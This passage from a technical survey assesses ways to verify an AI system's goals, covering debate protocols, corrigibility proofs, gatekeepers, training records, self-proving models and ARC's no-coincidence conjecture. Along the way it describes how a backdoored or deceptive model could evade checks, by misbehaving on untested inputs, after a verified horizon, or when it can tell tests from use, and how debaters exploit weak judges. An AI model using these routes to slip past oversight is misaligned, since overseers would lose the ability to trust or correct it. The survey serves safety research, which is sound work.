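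The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed the simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and says that 66 do. If most do not, at least 17 of the 66 must not support it. Without knowing which ones, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a chance of at least about 26 per cent of catching a false claim. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single false claim could overturn her argument, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 2 per cent. He may therefore object that her argument is too sensitive to individual errors, and she then loses at once.

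The general version measures sensitivity with a number called fractional block sensitivity, which is 66/17, or about 3.9, in the first example and 50 in the second. If it is at most ρ in each of d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For example, if Alice supports each claim with 99 smaller ones for three rounds and ρ is 4, there are 970,299 final claims, but repeating the debate 300 times, with one human judgement each time, catches a false answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

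This protocol works for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that the protocol is close to the best possible. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any protocol that uses human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ judgements. Improving on this would require knowing something about the structure of human judgement.

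### Debate with real judges

All these theorems assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people who may start with the wrong belief. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with each copy arguing for one statement. About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

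Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements. The debate result is encouraging, but the judges were still unreliable, since guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues also claim that the improvement carried over to related questions, but the increase they report, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

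Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall was not quite significant. In some groups of AI judges that discussed their answers, judges who began with the correct answer abandoned it more often than mistaken judges adopted it. Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. Anyone planning to supervise more capable systems with a chain of AI judges therefore cannot assume that debate will always favour the truth.

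### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no arrangement of supervisors can solve the problem. His argument begins with systems that modify themselves. Let Φ be a procedure that turns any program into its next version, where the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour. He counts a program that never outputs anything as unsafe, and assumes that Φ keeps such a program unsafe and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Being safe exactly when the next version is safe is then a non-trivial behavioural property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program.

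His theorem does not support his conclusion that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. In his own example, the desired property is giving an answer on every input, and Φ changes each program so that it answers on no input except possibly 0. No next version has the property, so an algorithm that always predicts failure is always right. The problem in his theorem is undecidable because we may not know whether the current version has the property.

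His conclusion is true for some other procedures. Suppose the current version only prints a description of a machine M and an input w, and the next version simulates M on w and then opens the safe. The current version is always safe, but the next version is safe exactly when M never halts on w, so no algorithm can correctly predict the effect of every such change.

Developers do not need an algorithm that can decide whether any given change is safe if they can refuse changes that lack a proof. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that a system should modify itself only when a proof accompanies the change, which makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system. By Löb's theorem, the system cannot generally prove that its own proof rules are reliable. But developers who trust those rules can conclude that every later version will be safe, provided that the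 system cannot remove the proof requirement. The requirement will also block some safe changes for which nobody has found a proof.

### Does every supervisor need a supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita next considers a tower of AI systems in which each one supervises the one below. He argues that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, because a weaker one would miss some misbehaviour. If the supervisor is equally general and can modify itself, nobody can certify in advance that it will go on supervising correctly. Adding another supervisor moves the problem up a level, so a finite tower always has an uncertified system at the top.

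If a weaker supervisor can only see how a system behaves on a fixed set of inputs, the system can deceive it by misbehaving on one input outside that set. But a weak verifier need not be restricted in this way. The verifier in the sum-check protocol does little work, yet it can check a claim about 2¹⁰⁰ inputs because it has the formula and can question the prover.

He also assumes that every supervisor in the tower keeps modifying itself, but a program that checks proofs does not need to. It can be a short, fixed program that people inspect once, and it can still check proofs about systems far more complicated than itself. The regress then ends with a program that people have read and a set of logical rules that they accept. They may be mistaken about either, but any mathematical proof carries this risk, and it does not grow as the supervised system becomes more capable.

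Gumbau Mezquita's argument is stronger when nobody can state exactly what the supervisor should check. A small checker can verify a proof that a network never opens the safe, but it cannot determine whether people want the safe kept shut. A checker may also be unable to verify the claim "this system's goal is G". Whether "goal" means a reward function or an internal state, someone has to choose a definition before there is anything to prove.

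Debate allows less precise claims because a person makes the final judgement. But if a network's goal is a disposition, a claim about it covers every possible input, and one exception makes it false. Suppose Alice claims that a network with 100 input bits never opens the safe, and divides the inputs in half in each round. If only one input opens the safe and Bob cannot find it, his chance of reaching it by choosing at random is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. This argument is as sensitive as the claim that a large number has no factors, so Bob would be entitled to reject it even if the network were safe. Alice would need a different kind of argument, such as many independent experiments on the network's internal workings. The judge would then have to decide what each experiment shows about the network's goal, and a better debate protocol would not help a judge who cannot do this correctly.

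## Assumptions under which goals could be verified

The impossibility results assume conditions such as unlimited running time or a verifier that must judge every program. Developers can change some of these conditions by limiting how long a system runs, refusing any system that comes without a proof, or recording all of training. Each of these choices removes one obstacle but leaves others.

### A limited horizon

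In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) studies corrigible agents, meaning agents that let people correct them or shut them down. Using the same kind of construction as in the proof of Rice's theorem, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent might ever violate corrigibility. He argues that this remains true if the verifier can consult a debate protocol or another current oversight method.

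If the agent and its environment use no random numbers, a limit of H steps removes this obstacle, as Pérez-Acle's time limit did. For agents that do, Nayebi counts an agent as safe if the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. He claims that an efficient randomised test can decide this for every agent, provided H is not too large. The test simulates the agent many times and reports "safe" if the estimated violation rate is below a quarter.

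The proof does not support this claim. An agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of a thousand is unsafe by Nayebi's definition, but the test will almost always estimate a rate far below a quarter and approve it. A better fast test is unlikely to exist. Consider an agent that picks true or false at random for each variable of a 3SAT formula, and disables its off switch only if its choices make the formula true. The probability of a violation is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast test that was correct for every such agent would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and 3SAT is NP-complete. Repeated simulation can distinguish agents that never violate the rule only from agents that violate it often.

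Nayebi also says the developer could keep the weights private with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier of a claim and reveals nothing else. In his construction, however, the verifier runs the test itself, so it needs a copy of the agent.

The horizon is also a weakness, because an agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave passes every check. Nayebi has in mind horizons of thousands of tokens, as in current safety evaluations, but an agent that works for a week produces far more. The developer could stop every agent at step H, but its effects would continue, for example through another program it might have started. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility covers this case by requiring every agent that an agent creates to be corrigible too, so the verified horizon would have to include those agents.

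### A gatekeeper who may refuse

Rice's theorem concerns verifiers that must classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle asks what a gatekeeper can achieve with a more modest duty. Let P be the set of programs that obey the rules, O the programs that the gatekeeper must admit, and A the programs that it does admit. The gatekeeper succeeds if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that it admits everything it must and nothing that breaks the rules. Programs in P but outside O are optional.

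Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper who always reaches a verdict can succeed exactly when some decidable set contains O and is contained in P. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, the set need only be confirmable. In each case, the programs a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set, and a gatekeeper can succeed by admitting exactly the programs in any such set. When O equals P, the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, and the earlier impossibility result applies again.

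In his simplest example, the gatekeeper must admit every program that consists of two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. Anyone can recognise these programs by their form, and all of them keep the safe shut, protect the secret and answer every request. Linux works on the same principle when it lets users add small programs, called eBPF programs, to its core, and admits only those that a built-in checker can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the computer checks before running the program.

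A gatekeeper also rejects some harmless programs. To measure how many, Pérez-Acle enumerated every machine of a simple kind with three, four and five internal states. A list that admits only machines without the forbidden instruction never admitted an unsafe one, but it admitted only 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. For confidentiality, the share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. A better list could admit more of the safe machines, since an algorithm can classify machines this small exactly.

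The theorem establishes when a suitable list exists, but not how to find one. For any single network, the set containing only that network is decidable, but it is a suitable list exactly when the network is safe, so checking whether it is suitable means answering the developer's original question. Developers therefore need a family of networks that includes useful ones, and a proof that covers the whole family. Small image classifiers trained to be easy to verify come close to this, though they are somewhat less accurate. No such family is known for large language models.

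### A training process in plain view

A user can rule out the white-box backdoors in random Fourier features by verifying both the training run and the source of its random numbers. Besides the ways of supplying trustworthy random numbers described earlier, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests that the trainer could prove it drew the numbers correctly.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes a less computationally demanding kind of evidence, originally meant for disputes over who trained a model. The trainer shows that it did the work of training and carried out the steps correctly. The verifier recomputes only some of the steps between recorded states of the model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes this from a proof of inference, which certifies that a given output came from a given model.

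Checking a sample of training steps works well against widespread cheating. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, 300 random checks find at least one false step about 95 per cent of the time. But if only one step in 100,000 is false, the same 300 checks find it 0.3 per cent of the time. A single altered step could be enough to insert a backdoor. A cheater could also tamper with the starting weights without falsifying any step, so the verifier must always check those weights.

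Another approach is to verify the result of training without examining the process. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives protocols for certain classes of Boolean functions that let a verifier check a learner's result with far fewer resources than repeating the learning would take. Such a protocol certifies that the model's error on a given distribution of inputs is close to the lowest that a chosen class of models could achieve. This does not rule out backdoors, because a backdoored model can be just as accurate.

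These methods all address a dishonest trainer. A proof that training was honest does not by itself rule out that it produced a bad goal. ARC suggests, by analogy with its impossibility proof, that the record of training could still help. In that proof, the attacker's key would expose the backdoor. When a model becomes deceptive in training, no attacker holds a key, but the developers can see every step that produced the model. ARC therefore proposes studying a version of the defendability game in which the defender sees the attacker's whole computation, though it claims only that such information can "perhaps" make detection efficient. It also suggests versions in which the original function must come from a dataset, or in which the attacker has a limited computing budget.

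The analogy is weaker than it first appears. The attacker's key is a short string, and the defender knows how to use it to compute the correct answer and compare that with the model's output. A complete record of a model with a billion weights over a million training steps contains 10¹⁵ numbers, and nobody knows what to compute from them. The final weights already determine the model's behaviour, so the record could only make facts about that behaviour easier to extract.

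### Proofs built from an explanation

A developer could also supply a proof along with the model. Any proof much shorter than checking every input needs some insight into how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether explanations of a network's mechanism can supply that insight.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had about 8,300 weights and a single layer of attention, and on average the models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs. The researchers found that a model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the model copies the number it attends to.

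A proof in this sense is a calculation on the weights that gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, together with an argument that the calculation is valid for any model of this design. The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average of what each number contributes. Because of this, if the model is right on certain simple sequences built from an input's own numbers, it is also right on that input. These sequences contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), so the proof covers only about 64³ combinations. The shortest proofs consider only two numbers at a time. They replace parts of the network with the simple pattern that the explanation describes, and assume that everything left over reduces accuracy as much as possible.

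| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers and bound the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

Using part of the explanation made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation of a network, since a poor explanation leads to a long proof or a weak bound.

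The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. A real network never matches its explanation exactly, and although the mismatches are small and mostly cancel, a proof must allow for the worst combination unless it can show that they cancel. For example, the sum of 100 independent errors of +1 or −1 is typically about 10, but the worst case is 100. When they simplified several of the model's weight matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

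In principle, the method can also prove claims about safety. It bounds the average of any score that someone can define, such as one that is 1 when an output keeps the safe shut and 0 when it doesn't. But the bounds would have to be much tighter to be useful for catastrophic actions. The proof with 34 million operations only guarantees an error rate of at most 4.7 per cent, about 60 times the true rate.

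### Answers that come with a proof

A developer could train a model to prove that each of its answers is correct, instead of proving something about the whole model. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call this a self-proving model in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The model gives an answer and then replies to questions from a fixed verification algorithm, which accepts or rejects the answer. This is an interactive proof, as in the sum-check protocol, with the trained model as the prover.

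The guarantee combines soundness, a property of the verifier, with verifiability, a property of the model. Soundness means that on every input, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the model does and however much computing power it has. Verifiability means that, on average over inputs from a given distribution, the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability β. The model is therefore right on such inputs with probability at least β − s. Soundness is more useful to an individual user because it applies to their particular input.

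Amit and colleagues trained a transformer that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and proves that its result is correct. Such a proof can be short. Suppose the model outputs 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, along with the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any common divisor of 1,071 and 462 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 21.

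This approach avoids the problems of undecidability, obfuscation and backdoors because the verifier never inspects the model. A backdoored model could refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, but the verifier would almost always reject the wrong answer. A developer who blocked all unproved outputs could therefore use a model without knowing its goal. The guarantee covers only correctness, so a model could still choose among several correct answers to serve some other aim.

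It also requires a task with a defined right answer and a person who can write a sound verifier for it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes that most earlier work of this kind relies on such handwritten verifiers, and studies verifiers that learn. Learned verifiers could handle vaguer tasks, but they are themselves programs that nobody wrote line by line. Human checkers make mistakes too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that much of the work on checking model outputs assumes the checker is correct, and studies a person who may not be. If the checker can be fooled, a persuasive model may get false answers accepted with probability far above s.

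### Proofs about the outside world

People usually care less about a system's outputs than about their effects. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a three-part framework for verifying those effects. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. For a program that controls a dam, the world model would describe how the water level responds to rain and to opening the gates. The specification would require the level to stay below the top of the dam.

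Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. He argued that it is not feasible to model something as complicated as a human body in enough detail to rule out harm to it, or to measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

Defenders of the framework could reply that a world model does not need to be exact. A model of a dam can include a range of rainfall and faulty gates, so that the proof covers every case the model includes, just as a network verifier proves a property for a whole region of inputs. Engineers already reason like this about dams and aircraft. But if the model leaves out a possibility, such as somebody wedging a gate open, the proof would remain valid even though the dam was unsafe. The reply is much less convincing for a general assistant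 that talks to millions of people, because its world model would have to cover how people react to what they read.

### Surprising behaviour has a reason

ARC has proposed that if a program has a property that would be an astonishing coincidence in a random program, then some short explanation of the property should exist. Such an explanation would be close to the short evidence of safety that network verifiers lack. ARC's 2025 post *A computational no-coincidence principle* states the principle precisely for reversible circuits, in which each output comes from exactly one input.

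Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier V, which reads C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C with the property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

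A random circuit would satisfy P only by coincidence. Each of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of leading to an output that also ends in n zeros, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, about 1,000 of the roughly one million such inputs should violate P, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that satisfies P almost certainly has some structure that explains it, and the advice π would describe that structure.

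The verifier V may be unsound, accepting some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects 99 per cent of random ones. If V had to be sound, the conjecture would imply that the "no" cases of NP-complete problems always have short evidence, as the "yes" cases do, and most theorists doubt this. Because V may be unsound, its approval is a reason to believe that a circuit has the property but not a proof.

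Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. If P = NP, V could check the property without any advice, and the conjecture would be true. Disproving it would therefore require proving that P ≠ NP, which is far beyond current methods.

The conjecture is also compatible with the cryptographic results, because it states only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone can find it. For an obfuscated program that never opens the safe, the advice could consist of the original program and the obfuscator's random choices. Someone who has only the obfuscated version can't find them. Whether the conjecture helps with learned programs therefore depends on where the advice would come from.

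*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that a second process of gradient descent, running alongside a network's training, might learn an explanation of the network as it develops. The explanation would be a set of features calculated from the weights. Developers would judge it by whether an estimating procedure given these features correctly predicts the network's high average reward. They could then look for new inputs on which the network does well for some other reason, a task ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. If training built up a hidden goal step by step, the explanation might be able to follow each step. This remains a hope, and no experiment has shown it working on a large model.

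*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes comparing neural networks with wide networks that have random weights, rather than with random circuits. A good baseline should have no structure of its own, so its outputs on different inputs should be almost independent. In wide networks, this requires an activation function (the function each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs) that averages zero when its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ReLU averages about 0.4, so in a very wide random ReLU network, two inputs at right angles to each other produce outputs with a correlation of about 0.3 after one layer and 0.6 after three. Subtracting the average from every ReLU's output removes this correlation.

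### Estimates from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest that proofs could avoid compounding errors if they established a well-founded estimate of typical behaviour instead of a worst-case guarantee. ARC pursues this idea and uses random sampling as its benchmark. A good explanation of a network should make it possible to estimate the network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

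For example, suppose a ReLU neuron gives weights of 3 and 4 to two inputs that follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average to within about 1 per cent from random inputs takes roughly 21,000 samples.

The advantage is greatest for rare events. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than six standard deviations about once in a billion draws. A formula gives this probability immediately, whereas sampling would need billions of runs to observe a few cases. If this worked for trained networks, developers could estimate the risk of a catastrophic action that no test had triggered.

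In a network with several layers, the outputs of one layer are not normally distributed or independent, so an estimator must also track how they vary together. ARC has extended such estimates to wide networks with random weights, where they can reach a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. But training creates dependencies between neurons that these networks lack. The dependencies responsible for a hidden behaviour are the ones most likely to matter, and an estimator that missed them would give a precise but falsely low estimate of the risk. Unlike a flawed proof, the estimate would give no sign that it was wrong.

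### High probability instead of certainty

Many of the impossibility results concern verifiers that must always be right. Whether it helps to require only a high probability of being right depends on what the probability is taken over.

Letting the verifier use random numbers does not help if it must still work for every program. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised method classified every program correctly with a probability of at least two-thirds, an ordinary algorithm could do the same with certainty. Similarly, a randomised gatekeeper that must never admit a forbidden program can do no more than a deterministic one that may keep programs waiting. Random numbers do help against a dishonest prover, as in the sum-check protocol, where the chance of error is small for every claim.

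Stating the goal as a probability over inputs removes several obstacles, because random tests work on any program that finishes its runs, however opaque. The guarantee depends on how similar testing is to use. Suppose a model fails on at most one in a million inputs drawn from the test distribution, and no group of inputs is more than 100 times as common in use as in testing. The model then fails on at most one input in 10,000 in use. This similarity assumption no longer holds if an attacker sends an input that testers would almost never draw, or if the model can tell tests from use.

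A developer can also train repeatedly until a verifier approves a network. Suppose a sound verifier approves only one in ten of the networks that a training procedure produces, and the runs are independent. A developer who trains 44 networks then has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one that the verifier approves, and the approved network is safe to use however many others failed. The verifier must be sound, because retraining until a network passes an unsound test also selects for networks that the test misjudges. Repeated training is affordable for small networks, but not for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

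### Writing the goal down

Each of these approaches starts from a statement that someone has already made precise: a forbidden action, a score, a right answer or a specification. "Never opens the safe" is precise enough, but "has a good goal" is not. Nayebi responds by choosing a limited goal that developers could write down, instead of trying to capture everything people value. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five quantities:

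1. Deference: waiting for a person's approval before acting.
2. Access to the off switch: keeping it working.
3. Truthfulness: saying only things that are true.
4. Low impact: avoiding actions that close off future options.
5. Usefulness: doing the task.

The weights are far enough apart that the top priorities override the task. In the simplest version of Nayebi's model, the agent can act immediately, wait for approval or shut itself down. He proves that the best policy is always to wait, to be truthful, to keep the switch working and, within those limits, to be as useful as possible. This follows fairly directly from the definitions, because the largest weight rewards waiting and penalises both alternatives.

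Nayebi shows by example that a corrigible agent is not necessarily beneficial. In the example, a careless supervisor approves every request, including one for a harmful action. The agent waits for approval and then takes the action, without breaking any of the rules on deference, honesty or the off switch. Nayebi's proof of a benefit assumes that the supervisor refuses any action that looks worse than shutting down.

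Some parts of the goal, such as truthfulness, are also harder to check than they seem. Nayebi defines truth for messages in a small formal language where every sentence has a fixed list of situations that make it true, but sentences in everyday language have no such list.

The larger difficulty is that a learned program may not pursue the goal its developers wrote down. Nayebi's theorem for multi-step agents covers learned goals, but it assumes that the agent's learned version of the five quantities is nearly right in every possible history, and that the agent nearly maximises the true sum. Testing can't establish the first assumption. The bound on the probability of failure also weakens very quickly as the number of steps grows. Unless the developer limits the size of rewards, the theorem requires the agent to value each step at most a third as much as the one before. At exactly a third,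 the bound over 20 steps multiplies the errors by about 1.7 billion. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a learned agent unless its errors are almost zero.

Writing down a goal gives a verifier something to check, but someone must still show that the trained network pursues it. None of the assumptions in the table below provides a written goal or establishes that the network pursues it, and each also has its own gap.

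| Assumption | Result it avoids | What supports it so far | Gap of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited horizon | Undecidability over unlimited time | Simulation settles cases without random numbers and reveals frequent violations | Rare violations, and harm after the last step |
| Gatekeeper may refuse | Undecidability for every program | A theorem on when a suitable list exists | A list that includes useful learned programs |
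| Visible training | Backdoors hidden in random numbers | Ways to check that training followed the agreed steps | A method for finding a bad goal in an honest record |
| Proof from an explanation | The cost of trying every input | A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy for tiny transformers | Small errors that add up in larger networks |
| Proof with each answer | Obfuscation and backdoors | A model that proves its greatest common divisors | Tasks without a defined right answer |
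| Accurate world model | Proofs that cover outputs but not their effects | A framework, and practice in narrow engineering | A model of how people react |
| Surprising behaviour has a reason | The lack of short evidence for every safe network | A conjecture, and estimates for random networks | A way to find the reason in a trained network |
| High probability | Worst-case hardness | Statistical bounds from tests | Attackers, unfamiliar inputs and very rare failures |
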